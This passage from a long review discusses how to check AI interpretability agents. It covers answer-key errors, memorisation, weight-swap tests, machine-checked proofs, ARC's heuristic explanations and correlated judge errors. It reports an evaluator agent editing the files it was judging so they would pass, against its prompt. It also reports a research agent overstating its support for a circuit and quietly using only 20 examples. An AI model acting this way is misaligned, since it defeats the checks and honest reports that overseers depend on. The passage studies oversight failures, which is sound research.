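In some cases where the agent disagreed with the experts, the published analysis itself turned out to be doubtful. For example, head 2.6 in Pythia-160M is labeled a "previous-token head" in the answer key, which means it attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases.

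The label comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which kept a head in its analysis if the head scored above 10% on a test for its supposed function and if ablating it made the model worse at the task. A head could meet this standard and still do something else much of the time. A head's function can also change during training. Head 4.6 in the same model stopped acting as a name mover after about 30 billion tokens of training. The answer key describes the finished model, so it lists this head as an induction head (a head that helps continue repeated patterns). An agent that studied an earlier version could describe that version correctly and still lose marks.

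The answer key for the box-tracking circuit has a bigger problem. It puts 40 heads in one group, "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the box that the prompt asks about and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples, and only 12 attended most strongly to the correct object in at least half of them. Head 24.5 did so in 17% of examples, and in 66% its output most favoured one of the wrong objects. A head can contribute to a task without always fitting its group's description, but an agent's accurate description of head 24.5 might well not match "value fetcher".

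An answer key can also be accurate but miss a more general explanation. Wang and colleagues found two heads in the IOI circuit that make the correct name less likely. They called these heads "negative name movers" and guessed that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later gave a more general explanation for one of them, head 10.7. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's probability. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it makes a second "love" less likely. In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 suppresses it.

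When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across ordinary web text. Haklay and colleagues' answer key still uses the 2022 description for GPT-2 small, so an agent that discovered copy suppression by itself could score no higher than one that wrote "works against the name movers".

### The same answer from different evidence

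Comparing final explanations also leaves out how the agent arrived at them. Haklay and colleagues consider the agent's ability to test and revise its hypotheses a key advantage over the one-shot baseline, but none of the three scores measures it.

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, give an example of what such scores can miss. They ran MechEvalAgent, their previously mentioned system for checking interpretability research, on an AI agent's attempt to replicate the IOI study. The research agent reported that its results "strongly" supported the published circuit. But when its own code ran the circuit by itself, the circuit kept −4.2% of the full model's preference for the correct name, meaning that it leaned very slightly towards the wrong one. A judge that compared only the conclusion with the published paper would have given the agent full marks. Bai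 and colleagues suspect that the agent may have been repeating a conclusion it remembered from its training data.

The research agent also replicated the acronym circuit, but it computed its main result on only the first 20 examples and did not say so. It reported a correlation of 0.66, while MechEvalAgent got 0.72 on the full dataset. The human expert who reviewed the project did not find this problem.

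Checking the process in this way seems feasible. Across 30 projects by agents and people, MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that human experts had identified, and 51 that they had missed. It agreed with the experts more than 80% of the time, but only about 45% of the time when it could neither see nor run the code. The experts spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. However, they were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them reviewed each project. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating in ways that justified a pass, even though its prompt forbade edits.

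### Remembering the circuit

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit, without giving it tools or web access. Claude recited most of the published answer, listing the heads by number. It got all 16 heads right in five of the six groups, and added two wrong heads to the sixth, the duplicate token heads. But in its notes it got the task backwards, writing that the model should predict the repeated name.

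The researchers could easily have missed this. Claude never mentioned during its investigations that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, although the one-shot system described head 9.9 as implementing a "name mover" pattern. Its answers also contained mistakes, which would normally suggest that a model is working things out for itself.

GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised the circuit, but less accurately. It correctly named 9.6 and 9.9 as name movers, but described head 10.7 as suppressing the subject's name, when it actually works against the correct answer. The judge might therefore reject a correct explanation of head 10.7 because the explanation conflicts with what it memorised, or accept a vague explanation of head 9.9 because it recognises the number. The agent's summary for head 9.9 begins with "Layer 9, Head 9", so if the judge received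 it in that form, it could have identified the head without reading further.

A model can also guess an answer it hasn't memorised. When asked about the box-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no specific information. It then described how such a circuit would have to work. The circuit would link each object to its box, find the box in the question, and copy that box's object to the output. This is broadly what the paper found. Researchers have studied only a few kinds of circuit in detail, so a model has few plausible answers to choose from.

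This is a problem for a common way of ruling out memorisation. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) asked agents to identify a paper's title, authors, journal and year from anonymised replication materials. The agents rarely could, and the study concludes that they probably worked from the materials rather than from memory. That is reasonable evidence against direct recall, but Claude's answer about the boxes would have passed the same check, even though Claude got the outline of the result without any data.

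### Shuffling the evidence

To find out whether Claude relied on its experiments or its memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results. They randomly shuffled the numbers that a tool returned, then mixed the shuffled version with the original:

(1 − *α*) · original result + *α* · shuffled result

Claude gets the real results at *α* = 0 and only shuffled ones at *α* = 1. If it were reciting the paper, its accuracy should stay about the same as *α* increases. On the IOI task, the accuracy of both the agent and the one-shot system barely changed until *α* went above 0.7, then dropped sharply.

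The drop shows that Claude didn't ignore the evidence entirely. The flat part is harder to interpret, because Claude could have relied on its memory or found the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives "Joseph" a weight of 0.81, and the shuffle moves this weight to a random word. At *α* = 0.6, "Joseph" keeps a weight of about 0.32 and the random word gets about 0.49. If each prompt has its own shuffle, the random word will be different every time while the recipient's name stands out in every prompt, so a careful reader could still find the pattern. At *α* = 0.9, the name's weight is only 0.08, and the pattern is much harder to see.

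The drop doesn't rule out that the agent used its memory when the data were real. The agent was instructed to base its conclusions only on experimental results. When those results contradict what Claude remembers, it may follow the instructions and get the answer wrong. When they agree, it can still use its memory to decide what to look for and when to stop. An agent that remembers that the circuit contains six kinds of head needs much less evidence to classify a head than one that has to invent the categories.

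It would also help to ask Claude for its best guess about each head without any experimental results, and score those guesses the same way. The gap between that score and the agent's would be a better estimate of what the experiments contributed. The runs at *α* = 1 don't quite provide this baseline, because shuffled results are misleading.

### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should change the model's output very little.

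An attention head has two sets of weights. The KQ weights (for "key" and "query") determine which tokens it attends to, and the OV weights (for "output" and "value") determine what it writes. The researchers swap each set separately between two heads, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. They define the distance between the heads as

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ (√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV)

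where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities before and after the swap. If *P* and *Q* are the two sets of probabilities and *M* is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*)

which is zero if the swap changes nothing. The researchers computed these distances for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples per task.

A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group. The standard measure of this is the *silhouette score*. If *a* is a head's average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group, its score is

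(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

For example, a head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2 scores 0.5. A negative score means the head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives average scores for random groups, the experts' groups and Claude's groups. The last column gives the rank correlation between the groupings' silhouette scores and their agreement with the experts, where 1 means that both measures rank the groupings in the same order.

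| Task | Random | Experts | Agent | One-shot | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

(The task about years is missing, probably because all eight of its heads belong to one group.)

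The experts' groups beat random ones on every task, so the measure reflects more than chance. Claude's groups also beat random ones, but on three of the five tasks they were clearly worse on average than the experts'. Individual runs varied a lot. Claude's best groupings for the acronym task scored 0.30, well above the experts' 0.16, though with only eight heads this could easily be luck.

On Pythia-160M, the silhouette score had essentially no relationship with expert agreement. The fault could lie in the swap test, the answer key, or both. Four of the seven expert groups for that circuit contain a single head, and the usual convention gives such a head a score of zero regardless of where it belongs. The experts also put two heads that both suppress repeated words in separate groups, because one suppresses the wrong name and the other the right one. A test of what heads do might reasonably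 group them together.

The swap test has an important advantage over the judge because neither Claude's nor GPT-5's memory can affect how a given grouping scores, although Claude could still remember the groups themselves. But the test checks only the groups, not the explanations. If the agent correctly grouped the three name movers but described them all as verb detectors, the wrong description would not affect its silhouette score. Two heads with different functions might also look interchangeable if both hardly affect the output, because swapping them would change little. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that addresses only some of the problems they found.

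### When the answers are in the training data

All six analyses appeared between 2022 and 2024, before Claude Opus 4.1 came out in 2025, so the agent may have matched a published explanation by investigating well, remembering the paper or guessing well. Suppose an agent that investigates properly matches the experts 90% of the time, and one that mostly relies on memory matches them 85% of the time. A match then multiplies the odds that the agent investigated properly by only 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06. The score may measure agreement accurately, but it provides almost no evidence of how the agent would do on a circuit that nobody has explained.

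The same applies to any benchmark with published answers, and hiding the answers from the agent during the test doesn't help if it saw them in training. To avoid this, researchers can build new networks with known workings, as described above, or use human analyses that the model can't have read. Khan and colleagues used an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B from a paper published after the reported training cutoffs of the commercial models they tested. This works only until developers train new models on more recent text. To keep using the same circuit, researchers would have to leave the human analysis unpublished, but then other people couldn't check it for mistakes like the ones in the box-tracking circuit.

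## Small trusted checkers and machine-checkable explanations

An agent that remembers published papers can spoil a benchmark, but its memory wouldn't matter if people could check each explanation directly. Anyone can check a claimed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, whether the person who supplied them worked them out, guessed, or copied them from a friend. If a short program that people understand could check explanations of neural networks in this way, nobody would need to trust the explainer.

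### Certificates

To find the factors of 8,051 by hand, a person can divide it by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5 and so on) until they reach the 23rd, 83, which divides it evenly. To check the answer, they only have to multiply 83 by 97. The difference in effort is far greater for larger numbers.

The factors are a *certificate*, extra information that makes an answer easy to check. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) defines a certifying algorithm as one that takes an input *x* and returns both an answer *y* and a certificate *w* that *y* is correct. Some problems have a certificate for either answer. Mehlhorn's *Certifying Algorithms* gives the example of colouring a network's points with two colours so that no two connected points match. A host faces the same problem when seating guests at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they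 dislike. If this is possible, the certificate is a seating plan. If it isn't, the certificate is a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom dislikes the next, because people around such a ring can't alternate between two tables. The host can check either certificate without knowing how the program found it.

If a checker verifies every output, people have to examine only the checker carefully, as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* points out. Proof assistants, which are programs for writing formal mathematical proofs, often work this way. Under the *de Bruijn criterion*, a small, simple program must be able to check every proof, however complicated the software that found it. In the system that Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* describes, the search for a proof can go badly or run into bugs, but a theorem counts only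 if the small checker accepts a complete proof of the original statement.

A checker like this can stop the regress because people can read all of it, though they still have to trust a few other things. For example, Appel, Michael and colleagues, in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, built a minimal checker for proofs that machine-language programs are safe. People have to trust the logic it uses and the definition of "safe", as well as the checker itself.

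### Turning an explanation into a proof

A small trusted checker can't check the claim "this neuron responds to Colorado" because the claim isn't precise enough. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed how to make an explanation precise enough to check, using networks so small that they could also test every possible input.

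They trained 151 transformers on a task called Max-of-K, which is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiment, each input consisted of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so there were 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The transformers had one attention head and no MLP layers, and on average they were right 99.92% of the time. The researchers' explanation has three parts:

1. The head gives more weight to larger numbers, whatever their order.
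2. It copies the numbers it attends to into the output.
3. The direct path from the last number to the output, which bypasses the head, makes little difference.

On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by 1. If the input is 12, 50, 7, 49, then 50 gets about 77% of the weight, 49 gets almost all the rest, and the network outputs 50.

Gross and colleagues then wrote programs that read a network's weights and calculate a number *b*, and proved that

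accuracy of the network ≥ *b*

for every network of this design. The mathematical argument needs checking only once. After that, anyone can run the program on a new network and get a guarantee.

The explanation determines which shortcuts the program takes. The program replaces whatever the explanation leaves out with the values that would do the most harm, whereas an ordinary ablation might use an average. If the network still gets the right answer with these values, it must also get it with the real ones. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form of such a program as a verifier *V*(*θ*, *E*), which takes the weights *θ* and an explanation *E* and returns a worst-case bound.

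A checker of this kind has a big advantage over a judge, which may accept a false explanation because it sounds right. A false explanation of a Max-of-K network would lead to bad shortcuts, and the program would return a low bound, perhaps zero. The program could never return a bound higher than the network's real accuracy.

### Proof length and tightness

The simplest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs. It gives the exact accuracy but uses no explanation.

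A second kind of proof, which Gross and colleagues call cubic, checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. Take the input 12, 30, 50, 7. Its simpler versions use some of the same numbers, with 50 still the largest and 7 still the last, such as 12, 12, 50, 7 and 30, 50, 30, 7. If the network outputs 50 for all of these, it must also output 50 for the original. Roughly speaking, this is because the head computes a weighted average, so a mixture of 12s and 30s can't pull the output away from 50 more than the worse of the two would alone. There are only about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and another number, and the program has to check a few cases for each.

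Sub-cubic proofs avoid going through even these combinations. They rely on more of the explanation, for example by treating all sufficiently small numbers alike because the head gives them little weight. The table gives averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ (1.1 billion) |
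| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ (16,000) |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,000) |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick described below | 2²¹ (2 million) | 34.9% | 2¹³ (8,000) |

The last column estimates how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour fully if the explanation is right. Proofs that use more understanding leave fewer numbers to specify and tend to be shorter, but they guarantee less.

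The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. For inputs with 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the cubic proof takes under two minutes and guarantees 88.4% accuracy on average.

The last two rows show how much a small amount of understanding can improve a guarantee. Suppose one part of a network contributes *y* to a score and another contributes −*y*, where *y* is between 0 and 10, so the total is always zero. A program that takes the worst case for each part separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it uses a different *y* for each. If the program first moves the shared *y* from one part to the other, it gets the correct answer, zero. Gross and colleagues use a similar trick, based on knowing which quantities barely vary,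 and it doubles the guarantee with about the same amount of computation.

More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds. Some sub-cubic proofs assume that the head's attention depends only on the size of each number. Among the 151 networks, those that fit this assumption more closely tended to get tighter bounds from the same kind of proof.

The biggest obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. If 100 terms each randomly add or subtract 1, their total is typically about 10 away from zero, but a proof has to allow for a total of 100. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated each of the matrices behind the attention scores in a single-layer network, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

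A guarantee of 95.31% also allows for failures on up to about 787,000 inputs. The average network fails on only about 13,000, but we can't tell from the bound which ones. Someone worried about a rare trigger, like the year 2032 in Hilton's example, would need a theorem about what the network never does.

### Rival explanations and certified circuits

Proofs can also help settle disagreements between experts. Two research teams had studied the same small networks, trained on group composition (a generalisation of addition that includes combining rotations), and disagreed about which algorithm the networks used. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) proposed another explanation, then turned both it and earlier work into proofs. The new explanation gave tighter bounds with shorter proofs, so the comparison didn't depend on anyone's opinion of which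 account sounded better. But a weak bound doesn't show that an explanation is false. The explanation may be true but incomplete, or nobody may have found the best proof based on it.

When researchers claim that a few parts of a network, called a circuit, produce its behaviour, they usually test this on a sample of inputs. More recently, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove it for every input within a small distance of the ones they chose. They join the full network and a copy of the circuit so that both receive the same input. A verification program then tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set amount. To find the circuit, an algorithm starts from the whole network and removes one part at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

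They tested this on small image classifiers, including ones for handwritten digits and traffic signs. Depending on the dataset, only 9.5 to 46.5% of the circuits that passed the usual tests on samples matched the full network throughout the surrounding region. All the certified circuits did, by construction, and they were only slightly larger. On one dataset of small photographs, they had an average of 19 parts instead of 16. But finding a certified circuit took between 3 and 50 minutes, compared with less than a second for an ordinary one.

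Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs can't handle state-of-the-art models. These programs are also much bigger than a minimal proof checker, so people have to trust more code.

A certified circuit also may not be unique. Hadad and colleagues give an example with two input bits, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and six parts whose outputs combine by XOR, an operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The network always outputs *x*₂. One part outputs *x*₂, so that part alone is a perfect circuit. But two other parts output *x*₁ and *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and combining these also gives *x*₂. Both circuits match the network on every possible input, yet they describe different computations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists as an open question whether researchers should accept several valid descriptions or expect a unique one.

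### Mechanical tests and learned verifiers

*Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks explanations mechanically, without a proof. An explanation of a circuit implies that some differences between inputs shouldn't matter to a given part. If the head in a Max-of-K network passes on only the largest number, researchers should be able to replace its output on 12, 50, 7, 49 with its output on any other input whose largest number is 50. They make many random swaps throughout the circuit and measure how much of its performance the network keeps. Interchange interventions, which *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes, are similar. Researchers change a variable in a proposed algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and compare the outputs. These tests can work on much larger networks than proofs can, because errors that cancel out on average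 don't ruin the result. But they cover only the swaps that researchers try, so a false explanation can pass if its mistakes matter only on rare inputs.

Debate is a way of training models that is meant to produce the same asymmetry, where checking an answer is easier than finding it. In the version that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. The three hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one. In their experiment, the judge saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59.4% with random pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. Debate could work well for neuron labels, because a debater disputing the label "Colorado" needs only one passage about Denver that doesn't activate the neuron, and a program can confirm that it doesn't. For claims about why a model gave an answer,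 the judge may have nothing so simple to check and could side with the more persuasive debater.

In a *prover-verifier game*, a strong model learns to write answers that a weaker one can check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school maths problems in 2024. They trained a small verifier to recognise correct solutions, a helpful prover to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a sneaky prover to write wrong ones that would fool it. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. An explainer trained like this might write explanations that are easier to check. However, training the verifier requires problems with known answers, and the verifier is still a neural network, so its approval doesn't prove that a solution is correct.

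### Heuristic arguments

ARC, where Hilton works, funded the work by Gross and colleagues but thinks proofs will never be practical for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that a proof has to rule out every harmful interaction between a network's parts, including ones nobody has reason to expect, and that it is very hard to prove that something has no structure. For example, if nobody has found a pattern in the digits of π, it is reasonable to guess that a tenth of them are zeros, but much harder to prove it.

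ARC therefore wants to use *heuristic explanations*, which give a best estimate rather than a guarantee. They treat parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. In the example with 100 random terms, a heuristic explanation would give an estimated total about 10 away from zero instead of allowing for 100. If someone later finds a connection between the terms, the estimate changes.

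*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) uses a heuristic explanation to estimate the accuracy of a Max-of-K transformer with ten inputs. The estimated average probability that the network gives the right answer was 0.99992, and the true figure was 0.99990. For versions of the network with random noise in their weights, the estimates were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. Unlike a valid proof, a heuristic explanation can overestimate a network's accuracy and so make it look safer than it is.

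To measure how good an explanation is, ARC counts bits of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Its example is a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of them. With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin landing heads, so the total is 256 bits. Someone might notice that the last gate is an OR gate, which outputs TRUE three quarters of the time on random inputs. This observation costs 1 bit, and the total becomes

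1 + 256 log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107 bits

A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half. Specifying all the matching gates takes 23 bits, but no surprise remains, because "A or not A" is always true. Under this measure, an explainer can't improve its explanation by adding details that explain nothing.

Since 2025, ARC has focused on estimating a network's average output more efficiently than by running the network on random inputs. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how this could help with rare failures. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, and people would need around 10¹⁸ random samples to observe it. If they know the conditions are independent, they can estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million samples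 in total.

ARC expects an algorithm, not people, to use these explanations to make estimates, and they could be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. ARC doesn't require the algorithm to check that an explanation is true. Checking each one could multiply the running time by the number of parameters in the network, which ARC thinks would be impractical. In one version of the plan, a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network trains, and the two algorithms together have to be accurate on average over training runs. These explanations therefore aren't certificates, and people would have to trust the algorithm that produces them.

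So far, the method has worked only in very simple cases. ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in early 2026, is a collection of tiny networks for testing such methods. The researchers think they more or less fully understand one with 32 parameters, which finds the position of the second-largest of three numbers. Despite a lot of effort, they failed to understand a 432-parameter network that does the same for ten numbers as well. They found fairly exact formulas for five of its 16 hidden neurons. One of these, for example, computes the largest number so far (or zero, if none has been positive) minus the latest number. But they couldn't use these formulas to get a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

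Networks with random weights were easier. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports a method that estimates the average output of these untrained networks from their weights, without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though it was often slower in practice because nobody had optimised the code. The researchers don't yet know how to extend the method to trained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve it, calls that extension "remarkably hard".

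In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. Christiano thinks it very likely that everything a neural network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network.

ARC wants its explanations to reveal scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because it has a hidden goal. But *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* argues that an explanation of why a model performs well may leave out the hidden goal, because the goal doesn't affect performance. Someone at ARC replied that the organization has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it had the year before, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

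### Choosing what to prove

These methods are all still far from working on large models. Gross and colleagues reply that the problem is mostly with interpretability rather than proofs, because a proof can only be as good as the understanding behind it. The trick that doubled the guarantee supports this, but small errors could still add up even if someone understands everything important about a network.

 

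The effort of writing proofs is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2024, Gross and colleagues noted that people had formally verified very few large software projects, partly because such projects take a lot of work to start. AI systems now write long machine-checked proofs, and under the de Bruijn criterion, nobody has to trust the systems that wrote them. An explainer could write an explanation, a program that uses it to calculate a bound, and a formal proof that the bound always holds. A small checker could then verify the proof.

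Deciding what to prove may be the harder part. This is easy for Max-of-K because everyone agrees on what the largest number is, but nobody has a similar definition of "deceives the user" or "helps with a dangerous request". ARC imagines building a catastrophe detector from other AI models and estimating how often it would flag a model's outputs. Even a perfect proof that the detector almost never flags them wouldn't prove that they are almost never catastrophic. People would still have to trust the classifications of an opaque network, and a model smarter than the detector might find harmful outputs that it accepts.

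A proof also doesn't certify the accompanying English description. Gross and colleagues' programs read a model's weights and return a lower bound on its accuracy. They would return the same bound whether someone described the attention head as "looking for the most important number" or as doing something unrelated. Brute force gives the best bound without any explanation, so a high bound is evidence of understanding only if the proof is also short. Even then, the proof supports only the structure it uses, and someone has to judge whether the English describes that structure correctly.

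Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, considers the worry that contractors who verify software might hide the corners they cut by tampering with how the proof assistant displays formulas, so that people think it has proved something else. Paulson thinks it is paranoid to design proof assistants around such threats, but recommends making proofs legible so that sceptical readers can follow them without relying on a computer. An AI explainer could cause the same confusion without tampering, by writing a misleading summary of a valid theorem. People can guard against this by reading the formal statement and its definitions themselves. These may be short even if the proof is very long.

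This works only for claims that someone can state formally. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers still lack a general logic for getting from interpretability results to formal claims about mechanisms. Gross and colleagues could work out the details by hand for the claim "the head copies the largest number", but nobody has yet written a theorem for a checker to verify for the claim "the model's internal state represents this conversation as a test".

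## Agreement between independent methods

When nobody can state a claim precisely enough to prove it, researchers often look for a second method that reaches the same conclusion. Two methods with different weaknesses would go wrong in the same way only by coincidence, so the simplest explanation for their agreement is that the conclusion is true.

The philosopher Ian Hacking made this argument about microscopes in the early 1980s. Electron microscopes showed small dots in blood platelets that could have been artefacts of the instrument. But biologists could put the platelets on a tiny labelled grid and look at the same squares with a fluorescence microscope, which relies on quite different physics. The dots appeared in the same places. Hacking thought it would be an absurd coincidence if two unrelated physical processes produced identical patterns that weren't in the cell. The argument is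 convincing partly because an arrangement of dots is so specific, whereas two methods could easily agree by luck that a neuron is linked to "geography".

The philosopher William Wimsatt called a finding robust if people can detect, measure or derive it in several independent ways. In 1981 he warned about findings that only look robust. In his example, several mathematical models had suggested that natural selection between groups of animals rarely matters. The biologist Michael Wade then found that the models shared simplifying assumptions that favoured this result, so their agreement added little evidence for it.

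### Adding a second judge

In the earlier example, 70% of an explainer's explanations were right, and a judge accepted 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 explanations, it accepted 630 right ones and 90 wrong ones, so 87.5% of those it accepted were right. Now a second judge with the same error rates checks the 720 accepted explanations.

If a second judge's errors are independent of the first judge's, it accepts 567 of the right explanations and 27 of the wrong ones, so 95.5% of the explanations that both judges accept are right. If it repeats 80% of the first judge's false acceptances, it accepts 72 of the wrong ones, and only 88.7% of the explanations that both accept are right. If it repeats every verdict, the share stays at 87.5%, the same as for the first judge alone.

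The second acceptance multiplies the odds that an explanation is right by

(share of the 630 right ones it accepts) / (share of the 90 wrong ones it accepts)

In the table, the second judge always accepts 90% of the 630 right explanations.

| First judge's false acceptances that the second repeats | Odds multiplied by | Explanations accepted by both that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 3 | 95.5% |
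| 50% | 1.8 | 92.6% |
| 80% | 1.13 | 88.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 87.5% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 86.3% |

In the last row, the second judge makes things slightly worse, because it throws out some right explanations and no wrong ones.

Adding judges can't remove errors that all of them make. Suppose every language model would accept the same 30 of the 300 wrong explanations, and the judges' other errors are independent. If we keep only explanations that every judge accepts, 92.9% of those we keep are right with two judges and 93.9% with three. With ten judges, only 89% are right, because requiring unanimity discards about two thirds of the right explanations and none of those 30. A majority vote would discard fewer right explanations, but even with an unlimited number of judges, at most 700 out of 730 kept explanations, or about 96%, would be right.

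### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to get independent errors by having separate teams write the same program. In *N-version programming*, a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two of them will rarely fail on the same input.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. After each program passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Independent failures would have produced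 about 127 such inputs, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code.

The students had instructions not to discuss the project, and the shared faults that the researchers analysed all involved programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same result in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people to the same mistake. This could easily happen in interpretability. If a neuron fires on the commas in American place names, for example, any explainer is likely to say only that it fires on commas.

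Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these 48 failed together on 429 of the million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to draw a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes different. Programs from different agent systems, or in different languages, often failed on exactly the same inputs.

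Voting still helped. Single programs failed on an average of 387 inputs, while groups of three that voted failed on an average of 131. Voting also cut the worst result from 10,469 failures to 419. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But 10,296 of those included at least two of the 27 programs, out of 48, that never failed, so their majority was always right. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but when two programs had the same fault about circles, they outvoted the third.

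### Language models with the same blind spots

When one language model judges explanations written by another, the main question is how often the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between them.

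Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges. The judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that judges favour models similar to themselves. Measuring similarity takes some care, because two accurate models will agree on most questions whatever their errors are like. The researchers started from a measure called *error consistency*:

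(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a simplified version of the score, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed chance by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also takes into account which wrong answer each model chose and how confident it was.

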